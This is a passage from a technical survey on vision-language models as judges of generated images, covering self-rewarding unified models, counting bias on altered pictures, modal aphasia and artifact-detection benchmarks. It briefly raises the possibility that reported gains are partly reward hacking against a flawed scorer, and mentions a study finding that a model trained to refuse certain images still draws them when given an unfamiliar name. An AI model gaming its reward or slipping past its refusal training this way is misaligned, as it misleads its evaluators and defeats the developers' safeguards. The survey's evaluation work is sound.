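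LatentUM generates tokens that its understanding branch can read directly, and a separate diffusion model then turns them into pixels. Its judge evaluates the tokens instead of the finished picture, which saves computation but prevents it from detecting defects that the diffusion model introduces. The checks require objects to be complete and free of artifacts, but they can only test for this in the tokens.

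*Learning to Generate via Understanding* trained the unified model X-Omni on 50,000 text prompts. The reward is the probability that the model's understanding branch assigns to the words of the prompt, given the generated image, so the method doesn't require questions about the image.

All four methods report gains, but different scorers measured them. In the table, all scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

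| Method | Benchmark | Before → after | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRUM | T2I-CompBench | 82.2 → 86.6 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| SRUM, with reasoning before drawing | T2I-CompBench | 84.5 → 88.4 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| UniCorn | TIIF, short prompts | 71.0 → 74.7 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| UniCorn | GenEval | 78 → 82 | Object detectors |
| *Learning to Generate via Understanding* | GenEval | 68 → 81 | Object detectors |
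| *Learning to Generate via Understanding* | GenEval++ | 28.2 → 40.4 | GPT-4.1 |
| LatentUM | GenEval | 85 → 87 | Object detectors |
| LatentUM | GenEval2 | 21.4 → 31.3 | A multimodal model |

SRUM's abstract reports a larger gain, from 82.18 to 88.37, but this compares BAGEL without reasoning before the training to BAGEL with reasoning after it. The gains are about four points when the reasoning setting is the same before and after.

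A VLM used for scoring may make the same mistakes as the judge that supplied the reward, so some of the gain could be reward hacking. SRUM's gain on T2I-CompBench falls to about 2.5 points with older, more specialized metrics. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the older metrics' poor handling of complex relations. LatentUM's researchers similarly blame the detectors for its small gain on GenEval, and they show correct images that the detectors marked wrong. They may be right, but an outside reward model built for GenEval raised the same system to 92, so the detectors left plenty of room for improvement. The gain came almost entirely from counting and position, while both color scores fell slightly.

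### How much the judging contributes

A model can also improve by training on its own images without judging them. SRUM separates this effect from the effect of judging. On T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts require reasoning, BAGEL scored 43.8 before training, 45.4 after training on its own images without rewards, and 46.8 after training on them with rewards. So slightly more than half the gain came without judging. This makes sense because BAGEL reasoned in words before drawing the training images, which probably made them better than the images it draws without reasoning.

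Qwen2.5-VL scored both benchmarks. On GenEval, the unrewarded training lowered BAGEL's average from about 0.85 to 0.83, and the rewarded training brought it back to 0.85. The judge therefore contributed only about one or two points, but this is good evidence that the understanding branch can detect errors that the generation branch keeps making.

A larger outside judge didn't help much more than the model's own. In SRUM, replacing BAGEL's judge with Qwen2.5-VL-32B lowered the T2I-CompBench score from 88.4 to 88.0. When the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B wrote UniCorn's prompts and judged its images, the TIIF score rose from 73.8 to 74.4, and the score on WISE, a test of world knowledge, fell from 55 to 54. In the text experiments of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, judges from another model family helped most. BAGEL may judge these prompts about as well as the larger models do, or the quality of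 the judge may matter little here because much of the gain comes from elsewhere.

Self-training can also damage the judge. When UniCorn trained BAGEL only on the model's best images, without the three other kinds of training example, BAGEL's score on the image-understanding test MMBench fell from 84.6 to 24.3. A judge that weak could not supervise another round of training. With the other examples included, the score was 84.1, but understanding didn't improve overall. SRUM and LatentUM avoid the problem by freezing the judge while they compute rewards.

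### Why generation lags behind

If these models understand more than they can draw, the knowledge must get lost somewhere between their understanding and generation branches. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 animals, plants and places. A model answers questions about photographs of them to test its understanding, and draws them from descriptions that don't name them to test its generation. One description is of a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989, now standing near New York's stock exchange (the Charging Bull).

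The unified models that Li and colleagues tested answered 87% to 97% of the understanding questions correctly. Generation scores, which measure how closely an image resembles reference photographs, were 0.30 for BAGEL and 0.21 for Janus-Pro. These scores aren't comparable with the accuracy figures, since even a good new image won't match the photographs perfectly. But GPT-Image-1 reached 0.69, so the open models had a lot of room to improve.

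UniWorld-V1 and UniPic2 are the most informative cases. Both build on an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 98% of the understanding questions correctly, but the two models scored only 0.30 at generation. The ordinary generators FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.29, so connecting a generator to a model that recognizes almost everything in the test hardly helped it draw those things.

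A plausible reason is that the two parts share information only in limited ways. In BLIP3-o, for example, the diffusion model receives a set of visual features from the language model. The language model may be able to work out that the description refers to the Charging Bull, but this helps only if the features convey it in a form the diffusion model has learned to use. In BAGEL, the two branches have separate parameters and exchange information only through attention.

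Some of the results fit this explanation. Models in GIR-Bench drew better when the prompt named the subject than when it only described it, so part of the difficulty is working out the subject from the description. BAGEL's score rose from 0.30 to 0.34 when it reasoned in words first, which puts the answer into text that the generator can read. LatentUM tested the form of the link more directly by training two versions of its model that differed only in their image tokens. The version whose tokens preserved meaning followed prompts better than the one whose tokens preserved pixel detail.

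But a better link can't make up for what the generator never learned to draw. BAGEL still scored only 0.34 after reasoning, and a generator that has rarely seen the Charging Bull may draw it badly even when the prompt names it. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* attributes part of the problem to training that emphasizes understanding over generation. It also compares two versions of X-Omni that scored about the same on a test of image understanding (50.7 and 49.8) but very differently on GenEval (0.21 and 0.68). Training the weaker version with rewards from its own understanding branch raised its GenEval score to about 0.50. This was a larger gain than the stronger version made, but the result was still well below the stronger version's starting score.

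## Scenes that models can draw but cannot describe or answer questions about

The unified models in the previous section could often recognize things that they couldn't draw. Sometimes the reverse happens, and a model draws a scene that it or another model can't describe or answer simple questions about. This matters for AI feedback because a judge can't correct what it misreads. To show that judging is harder than generating, though, a study must measure both abilities on comparable tasks, and few do.

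### The Generative AI Paradox

The formal hypothesis of *The Generative AI Paradox*, mentioned in the first section, compares models with people. Let g be performance at generating and u performance at understanding, both on a task t. The hypothesis is:

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here ε is some reasonably large margin. The hypothesis is that a person who could draw as well as the model would understand pictures much better than the model does. This can be true even if the model is better at understanding than at generating. Suppose a model and a person both draw 60% of prompts correctly, but the model answers 85% of questions about pictures correctly and the person answers 98%. The hypothesis then holds for a margin of ten points.

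The researchers assumed, without asking anyone to draw, that an average person draws worse than Midjourney, the generator in their vision tests. This assumption is hard to dispute.

In the first vision test, Midjourney drew four images for each of 400 prompts, 100 from each of four benchmarks. The researchers counted success per prompt, because users normally pick the best of the four images. CLIP and OpenCLIP, models that score how well an image matches a text, had to choose the matching image from a pair. In easy pairs, the wrong image came from a different prompt. In hard pairs, it came from the same prompt but contained a subtle mistake. The table shows the results for the best OpenCLIP model.

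| Source of prompts | Midjourney succeeds | OpenCLIP, easy pairs | OpenCLIP, hard pairs | People, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 100% | 63% | 86% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| T2I-CompBench | 71% | 100% | 69% | 94% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The models fell well short of people, as the hypothesis predicts, but they did at least as well at choosing images as Midjourney did at drawing them. With easy and hard pairs counted equally, CLIP chose correctly 79% to 86% of the time, above Midjourney's success rate on all four sets of prompts. The researchers also point out that generative accuracy was lower.

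That comparison is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Random guessing is right on 50% of pairs but almost never produces a correct drawing, and the easy pairs raise the combined scores. On hard pairs alone, OpenCLIP scored below Midjourney on three of the four sets.

Hard pairs are a better test of AI feedback, because a judge in best-of-N also chooses among images made from the same prompt. OpenCLIP would pick the correct image over a subtly wrong one about 69% of the time, which is useful, but people almost always do better.

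In the second vision test, models answered 1,871 questions about Midjourney's images, such as whether an object was present or what color it was. People got 96% to 98% right, depending on the set of prompts, and the best version of BLIP-2, an early VLM, got 85% to 91%. Of the questions they answered, the chatbots BingChat and Bard got 80% to 87% and 56% to 74% right, respectively, though both sometimes refused to discuss pictures of people. Midjourney succeeded on 52% to 84% of these prompts, but again its scores aren't comparable to the others, because a successful picture has to get every detail right and a question covers only one. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all of five questions right only 59% of the time.

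All of these models are now obsolete, and the gap between models and people has shrunk on ordinary pictures. In 2026, researchers asked 16 VLMs to count the parts of ordinary animals and objects, and the models averaged 91.6%, against 98.9% for people. However, a model can answer such questions without relying much on the picture, because it has learned that dogs have four legs. To test whether a model uses the picture, researchers change the picture so that the usual answer is wrong.

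### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. People removed the unclear images, leaving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Five VLMs counted the legs correctly only 2% of the time on average, although they answered every question about ordinary pictures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the same developer as the image generator, got none right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also got none right, so the failure doesn't depend on a shared developer.

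The researchers made similar changes to logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Across all seven subjects, the models answered 17% of the counting and comparison questions correctly. About 76% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered images.

The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", which are closer to a judge's task. The models said yes to all of the ordinary pictures and wrongly said yes to 75% of the altered ones, so a (the share of good images accepted) is 100% and b (the share of bad images accepted) is 75%. If 70% of a generator's images were good, filtering them with such a judge would raise that share only to 76%.

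People had thrown out the failed drawings, so none of this shows that drawing a five-legged dog is easier than counting its legs. Generators are also biased toward what is usual. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the normal four.

Newer models do better but still perform poorly. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used Google's image model Nano Banana to draw 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows the usual number of some part, and the other shows an unusual number, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People checked every pair. Each question offers four numbers as answers, so random guessing would score 25%.

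The 16 VLMs in this test included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the usual pictures to 49.5% on the unusual ones, and in 77% of the errors on unusual pictures, the model gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the usual pictures (96.9%) but got 47.5% on the unusual ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B had the highest score on the unusual pictures, 64.6%.

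People scored 97.5% on the unusual pictures, but the comparison somewhat favors them. Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, all of whom had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures had unusual counts, so they knew to expect such pictures. The models had no such warning and ran with reasoning switched off. Still, adding a warning that some images were altered raised the models' average by only 4 points, and turning on reasoning raised the average of four open models by about the same amount.

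Reasoning has mixed effects in the older tests as well. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer and then fell, and that GPT-5 and Grok 4 were about as biased as the earlier models. But leading GPT and Gemini models counted the fingers correctly in the informal August 2026 test described in the first section. *CounterCount* therefore probably understates what the strongest models of late 2026 can do with time to reason, though by how much is unclear.

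When a picture showed fewer parts than usual, such as a dog with three legs, the models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when it showed more. Average accuracy on unusual pictures was 82% for houses but only 20% for insects and other crawling creatures.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15% of counting questions about altered images correctly, and nearly all its errors were the answers one would expect without looking at the image. It was also weak on medical images, where 32% of its answers were right, compared with 58% on whether an object was present and 85% on industrial images. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern.

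### What the bias does to a judge

A bias toward the usual answer has opposite effects on ordinary and unusual prompts. Suppose a judge accepts an image whenever its count of the parts matches the prompt, and it makes errors at the average rates in *CounterCount*.

For an ordinary prompt such as "a dog", a good image shows a dog with four legs. The judge accepts 92% of the good images, but it also accepts 39% of those with the wrong number of legs, because it miscounts them as four. If 70% of the generator's images are good, keeping only the accepted ones raises the share to 85%, but many images with accidental extra legs or fingers would still get through.

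For a prompt such as "a dog with five legs", the judge accepts only half of the images that do show five legs. But it rarely miscounts the legs of ordinary dogs, so it accepts at most 8% of those images. If the generator succeeds 30% of the time, at least 72% of the accepted images will be good.

So the bias makes a judge too lenient when the generator makes a mistake and too strict when the user asks for something unusual. The same reasoning should apply to relations between objects. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a test with 300 pairs of ordinary and altered images, includes scenes such as mice hunting cats. A judge that mistakes this for cats hunting mice would reject a correct drawing. These estimates assume that the judge counts legs at all. They also come from averages over many subjects, so a judge could be much better with houses than with insects.

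### Why the models miss what is in the picture

The images seem to contain enough information for the models to answer correctly, and the models' image encoders seem to preserve much of it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the VLMs' image encoders, and it did the leg-counting task with 95% accuracy. This doesn't prove that the language model could use the same information, since the researchers trained the classifier specifically for the task. But it makes poor image encoding an unlikely explanation for scores near zero.

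Instead, the models seem to recognize the subject and answer from what they know about it, as in the tracing of Gemma 3 4B described in the first section. In Vo and colleagues' tests, removing the background from the pictures raised accuracy from 17% to 38%. Alzahrani and colleagues wrote "this animal" instead of "this parrot" in their questions and found almost no change. So the picture itself triggers the usual answer, even when the question doesn't name the subject.

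Alzahrani and colleagues also measured attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the model's next word. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. Increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. That gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. The method also required people to mark the relevant parts in advance, and a judge checking new images wouldn't have those marks. If attention were the whole problem, we would expect a larger gain.

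### Describing a picture from memory

The models in these tests could see the picture. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, instead tested whether models can describe pictures they know how to draw. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous movie posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a list of requirements for each poster and graded both versions, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

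The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions about 45%. For example, ChatGPT-5 drew the poster for the second Harry Potter movie almost perfectly, but its description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added characters who aren't on the poster.

The gap is large partly because of the scoring. There is no complete list of things that a poster doesn't show, so the researchers collected the major inventions in the model's own outputs and required that they be absent. All of these inventions came from the descriptions, so the descriptions failed most of the added requirements. Smaller errors, such as a wrong object in someone's hand, mostly avoid this problem, and they were still five times as common in the descriptions.

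The choice of movie posters also favored drawing, because websites often show a poster next to the movie's title but seldom describe it in detail. The researchers excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok because neither could reproduce the posters. The test therefore shows that models can be much better at drawing than describing, but not that they usually are.

Controlled experiments make the result more convincing. Aerni and colleagues trained two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 synthetic faces from made-up names. They then gave the models only a name and asked about that person's eye color, hair color, hairstyle and accessories. The models were about three times as accurate in their drawings as in their answers, which were barely better than guessing (about 20%).

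Memorizing whole pictures can't explain all of this. In another experiment, the models learned invented words for shapes, positions, colors and patterns, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. They could then correctly draw combinations they had never seen in training. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in 97% of its images. But when asked in words what the position terms meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

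The researchers updated only the language model that handles both text and image generation, so the knowledge wasn't stored in a separate image component. But they trained it only to turn the new words into pictures, not to explain them. The result therefore suggests that learning to draw something doesn't teach a model to talk about it, more than it suggests that description is hard. The experiments with invented facts in the section on measurement suggest the same. In a separate case study, Aerni and colleagues showed that a model trained in text to refuse certain images can still draw them when a prompt uses an unfamiliar name.

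Models can also fail to give answers in an image that they can give in text. In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave unified models 2,164 questions to answer either in text or by writing the answer inside an image. The models did well in text but very badly in images. Their ability to copy a given answer into an image hardly predicted how well they answered questions that way, so poor lettering alone doesn't explain the failure.

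Judging a poster is a different task from describing one from memory. With its own drawing in view, ChatGPT-5 might easily notice that Harry is holding a sword but not know whether he should be. Modal aphasia is therefore most likely to hurt a model's judgment when the prompt names something without describing it, because the model then has to recall the description itself. If the prompt says "a boy holding a sword", the model only needs to look at the image.

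### Whether drawing helps a model understand

Aerni and colleagues suggest that a model could overcome the problem by drawing as part of its reasoning, so that it can look at what it knows instead of recalling it in words. This works only if the model can use the picture. In August 2026, Zhu, Kan and colleagues tested this in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* with six kinds of visual puzzle, including mazes, sliding blocks and cars leaving a crowded parking lot.

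The visual aid was a copy of the puzzle with grid lines and coordinates added. A model either drew this aid itself or received a correct one. The model then had to give a complete solution, which a program checked. The table shows the percentage of easy puzzles that each model solved in the fewest possible moves, averaged across the six kinds of puzzle.

| Model | Reasoning in text only | With its own aid | With a correct aid |
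|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 2.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| BAGEL | 2.5 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| LongCat-Next | 5.8 | 9.2 | 29.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22.5 | 45.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | not tested | 90.8 |

The correct aids helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising its score by 29 points, but most of the open unified models still failed nearly every puzzle with them. Across eight such models and six kinds of puzzle, a model's own aid gave a lower score than the correct one in only 12 of 48 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is understanding rather than drawing.

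This is a fair conclusion for the weakest models, but "understanding" here includes more than one ability. To solve a maze, a model has to locate the walls and plan a route, and it could fail at either. Many of the 48 comparisons are between two scores of zero, which can't show whether a better drawing would have helped a more capable model.

Drawing does matter for stronger models. Nano Banana 2 gained 22.5 points from drawing its own aids and another 27.5 when it received correct ones. The researchers also gave the same aids to VLMs of different sizes. On easy mazes, Qwen3.5-9B scored 25% with no aid, 45% with aids drawn by Nano Banana 2 and 90% with correct aids. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B never scored above 5% with any of these aids.

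Drawing more pictures didn't reliably help. In some earlier evaluations, models redrew the puzzle after every move, but they were also told how many moves the best solution took. Show-o2 solved 57% of the easy parking puzzles this way, but none when Zhu and colleagues removed the hint.

A wrong picture can hurt a model's performance more than having no picture. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 70% of easy mazes with no aid, 60% when the aid was random noise, and only 15% when the aid came from a different maze, even though it still had the original puzzle. The VLMs in the leg-counting tests relied on prior knowledge over what the picture showed, but here the model relied on a misleading picture over an accurate one. A judge that draws a reference image to compare with a generator's output could make the same mistake if its drawing is wrong.

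## Finding anatomical and rendering defects

In the counting tests of the previous section, each question named the part to count. A judge checking a generator's output isn't told which part to inspect, so it has to detect that one hand in a crowd has a sixth finger, or that a chair leg fades out before it reaches the floor.

### Kinds of defect

*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) divides visible defects into five kinds. A count anomaly is a wrong number of small repeated parts, such as fingers, teeth or wheels. In a topology anomaly, parts connect in an impossible way, as when two fingers merge, a foot floats free of its leg, or an arm passes through a table. A local rendering anomaly is a single part that is warped, smeared or collapsed, such as a hand that is only a lump. An anatomy anomaly affects the body as a whole, such as a third arm or a missing head. Plausibility anomalies include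 broken lettering and physical errors such as impossible reflections.

Unusual features aren't always defects. Some people are born with six fingers, and a thumb is out of view in many ordinary photographs. The guide *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) lists missing, extra and merged fingers and merged bodies as common signs of AI generation, but warns that bodies vary and that these signs aren't proof.

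People are especially hard for generators to depict. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants looked at 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Most participants saw no defect in 136 of the pictures of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of those with people and hands. Participants could also report that a picture looked unrealistic as a whole, so these figures overstate how often hands and bodies are malformed.

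### Four questions about each image

SalArt-VQA tests whether VLMs can find such defects, using 950 images and 3,681 multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues searched about 13,000 generated images for ones with a single obvious defect and ended up with 356, including 30 from an older dataset. They made another 119 by having a model redraw one body part in a generated picture until it came out wrong. For comparison, they added 356 real photographs of similar scenes and the originals of the 119 redrawn pictures.

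For each defective image, a model answers four questions in separate conversations:

1. Does the image contain an obvious defect?
2. Which of four regions, described in words, contains it?
3. Which of four boxes drawn on the image contains it?
4. Which of four descriptions says what is wrong?

The last three questions also offer "none of these", which is the right answer for the photographs and the unedited generated pictures. The later questions matter because a judge can flag a defective image for the wrong reason. In one example, a man has an extra finger on his left hand. Several models flagged the picture, but one located the defect in a banana and another in the man's right hand.

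The table shows results, in percent, for six of the 20 VLMs. Recall and specificity come from the first question, with specificity measured on real photographs. The last column is the share of unedited generated pictures for which the model correctly chose "none of these" all three times.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | All four right on defective images | No false claim on unedited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
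| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 93.3 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 100.0 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 96.6 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 100.0 | 1.9 | 20.2 |
| People | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught nearly every defect but flagged half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 flagged none of the real photographs and almost none of the defects. Sixteen of the 20 models flagged fewer than half of the defective images.

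The near-perfect human scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the images. They kept an item only if three reviewers agreed on it, so the test contains just defects that people find obvious. This makes the models' failures more striking, but it also means people wouldn't do as well on a typical set of generated images.

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro often failed to describe or locate the defect it had flagged. For 19% of the defective images, its description was wrong, and for another 27% the description was right but the region or box was wrong. It got all four questions right for 62% of topology anomalies but only 42% of local rendering anomalies. A program that used its answers to repair images would often redraw a normal hand and leave the defective one unchanged.

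### What a flag is worth

The share of flags that are right depends on how common defects are. If 50 out of 1,000 images were defective and the judges performed as they did in SalArt-VQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag 49 or 50 of the defective images and about 472 of the 950 clean ones. Only 9.5% of its flags would be right. Flash Lite would flag 42 defective images and 64 clean ones, so about 39% of its flags would be right. If half of the images were defective, 67% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flags and 93% of Flash Lite's would be right.

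However, a judge whose flags are less often correct can still be the better filter. With 5% of images defective, the images that Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts would contain about one defective image in 1,500, compared with one in about 110 for Flash Lite and one in 21 for GPT-5.4. The first figure is rough because it rests on only three missed defects. In the notation of the measurement section, a/b is about 80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.6 for Flash Lite. Like the strict judge in that section, Gemini 3.1 Pro suits a system that can generate new images cheaply, because it requires 2.1 images for each one accepted, compared with 1.1 for Flash Lite. Flash Lite is better suited to a system that spends money or human attention on every flagged image.

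All of this assumes that the judges pass defect-free generated images as often as they pass photographs, which is doubtful. The prompt instructs the model to treat any real photograph as free of defects, so a model can answer correctly by recognizing that the image is a photograph. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided false claims on the last three questions for 96% of the photographs but only 1% of the unedited generated pictures. Those questions refer to "the most salient artifact", which suggests that there is one, and one wrong answer among the three counts as a failure. The 1% is therefore not an estimate of specificity, but it makes it likely that these models raise more false alarms on defect-free generated images than on photographs.

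### Ability and threshold

A judge can miss defects because it can't see them or because it is reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. Suppose the judge forms some degree of suspicion about each image and flags the image if the suspicion passes a threshold. The theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve among clean images and another bell curve of the same width among defective ones. The measure d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations:

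d′ = z(recall) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge that ignores the image has a d′ of 0. A lower threshold raises recall and lowers specificity but leaves d′ unchanged.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash Lite both have a d′ of about 2.5 on SalArt-VQA, so by this measure they distinguish defective images from photographs equally well. Pro has a much lower threshold for reporting a defect. Claude Opus 4.6 may do as well as they do. It raised no false alarms on 356 photographs, so its d′ has no exact value, but it would be at least 2.3 if the true false-alarm rate is below 1%. Gemma 4 31B is clearly weaker, at about 1.6. The human raters made too few errors for an exact figure, but their d′ is probably above 5. Different thresholds therefore explain much of the difference among the best models, but not the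 gap between those models and people.

The other questions are more informative for models that almost never flag a defect. Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 21% of the defective images but chose the right description for 52%. In most of those cases, it had denied in a separate conversation that there was any obvious defect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first question measures how willing a model is to commit to an answer, as well as what it perceives. GPT-5.4 chose the right box at least 32% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it saw more than its 4.6% recall suggests, though not much more.

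The wording of the descriptions doesn't reveal which one is correct. When the researchers removed the images, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose an answer 68% of the time instead of saying there was no image, but it matched the correct answer for only 20% of the images. However, the model can use a description of the defect to decide where to look, and a model that can confirm an extra finger when the question mentions it may not find one by itself. Some of what looks like reluctance could therefore be a failure to search for defects.

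Developers set the threshold partly through wording, often in opposite directions. The judge's instructions in *Cosmos 3* (2026) ask for every defect, including subtle ones in the background. The instructions in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) ask only for severe and obvious errors and tell the judge to answer "No" if unsure. Neither instruction makes the judge better at detecting defects, and pressing a judge to find something can produce false alarms. In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024), GPT-4o reported a major defect even when the researchers drew a box around the better-drawn arm.

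### ArtifactLens

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, argue that VLMs already know enough to find defects and only need the right help. Their system leaves the VLM's parameters alone and changes how it receives the task:

1. An object detector finds the people, hands and faces in the image and crops the image around each one.
2. The VLM acts as several specialists, each with its own prompt for one kind of defect, such as a deformed hand or a missing leg. Each specialist sees a crop and the full image.
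3. The prompt includes ten labeled examples, chosen because they resemble the image. The researchers also arrange examples in pairs of similar pictures, one defective and one clean, so that the defect stands out.
4. A language model writes many versions of the instructions, and the system keeps those that work best on a set of labeled images.
5. The system flags the image if any specialist flags any crop.

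Language models wrote very cautious instructions for finding defects. Burgess and colleagues classified 96% of them as requiring strong evidence before flagging anything, and none as favoring detection over caution. They therefore asked for instructions at randomly chosen confidence levels, from near 0% to near 100%. Of the new instructions, 74% favored detection, and the average score with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.69 to 0.78.

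That score is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flags that are right. The researchers averaged F1 over five existing benchmarks of defects in generated people: SynArtifact, AbHuman, the Human Artifact Dataset (HAD), AIGC-HA and MagicBench. Defects are most common in the hands in all five.

The extra help raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.56 to 0.82, GPT-4o's from 0.22 to 0.80, and that of the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.02 to 0.50. These results used up to 5,000 labeled images per benchmark. With only 400 for examples and 200 for choosing among prompts, the score was still 0.74, which matters because developers may have to label new images whenever generators change.

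These gains are less impressive than they look because 65% to 71% of the images in these benchmarks are defective. If a share π of the images is defective, a judge that flags everything has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This averages 0.81 over the five benchmarks. The best version of ArtifactLens barely beats that score, and the version with few labels does worse. Almost any change that makes a judge flag more of these images, including bolder instructions, also raises its F1.

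Specificity and d′ are more informative, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of both. The table includes MagicAssessor and HADM, two detectors that other researchers trained on large sets of labeled images.

| Judge | F1 | Recall | Estimated specificity | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.56 | 44% | 80% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | 0.82 | 91% | 39% | 1.0 |
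| GPT-4o alone | 0.22 | 14% | 93% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o in ArtifactLens | 0.80 | 87% | 45% | 1.0 |
| MagicAssessor | 0.75 | 72% | 64% | 0.9 |
| HADM | 0.76 | 76% | 53% | 0.8 |

Most of the change in Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from a lower threshold for flagging an image. In ArtifactLens it catches twice as many defects, but it also flags about 60% of the clean images, up from 20%, partly because a single mistaken specialist is enough to flag an image. But d′ rose for both models, and more than doubled for GPT-4o, so the system also helps them tell clean images from defective ones. The claim that VLMs already have the necessary knowledge is therefore partly right. Better prompting brings them level with trained detectors, but no system in the table does this task well.

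The examples probably improve discrimination the most. On MagicBench, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.36 without them, but only to 0.74 without the specialists. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell less, by 0.05 without examples and 0.015 without specialists. Examples and rewritten instructions raised its F1 for animals from 0.49 to 0.68, but left its F1 for defects in the shapes of objects at 0.40.

The low values of d′ partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a defect. Burgess and colleagues had ten people look for deformed hands in 600 of the images. By majority vote, they identified only 62% of the hands that the benchmarks label as defective, for an F1 of 0.70. They split evenly on hands that were small, blurred, partly hidden or drawn in an artistic style. Models can learn each benchmark's labeling conventions from the examples, which the ten people apparently couldn't do, so a higher F1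 than theirs doesn't show that a model is better than people at recognizing deformed hands.

SalArt-VQA avoids such borderline cases, whereas the five benchmarks have disputed labels. It also measures specificity on photographs instead of the clean generated images that the five benchmarks contain. These two differences, along with the newer models in SalArt-VQA, probably explain why d′ is 2.5 on SalArt-VQA and 1.0 on the five benchmarks.

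### Detectors trained on labeled defects

The alternative is to train a detector on defective images, which are scarce in ordinary data. *HumanRefiner* (2024) points out that existing collections of human images consisted of photographs, where limbs are normal, or of art, and that none had many generated people with labeled abnormalities. Its AbHuman dataset was meant to fill that gap. HAD added images from SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, with labels for deformed, missing and extra parts. *MagicMirror* (2025) trained MagicAssessor, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 340,000 images.

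Current generators again appear weakest at people and animals in MagicAssessor's own scores. On a scale where higher is better, FLUX.1-dev gets 46 for people, 45 for animals and 90 for objects. The unified model Janus-Pro gets 22, 33 and 81.

Such detectors can lose much of their accuracy on images from another source. The clearest case in Burgess and colleagues' comparison is AHD, whose developers made training images by erasing body parts from real photographs. Its F1 was 0.79 on two of the benchmarks but 0.54 on HAD and 0.58 on MagicBench, where flagging every image as defective would score at least 0.80. Images with erased limbs are apparently poor training data for detecting the malformed limbs that generators produce.

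HADM, which was trained on HAD, seems to transfer better. It scored 0.87 on HAD's own test images and 0.81 on MagicBench, whose images come from newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. MagicAssessor scored only 0.75 on MagicBench, although its training images came from the same collection as the test. But flagging every image would score 0.80 on MagicBench, so HADM's result is only weak evidence that it recognizes the defects of generators it has never seen. HADM's score dropped to 0.61 on AIGC-HA.

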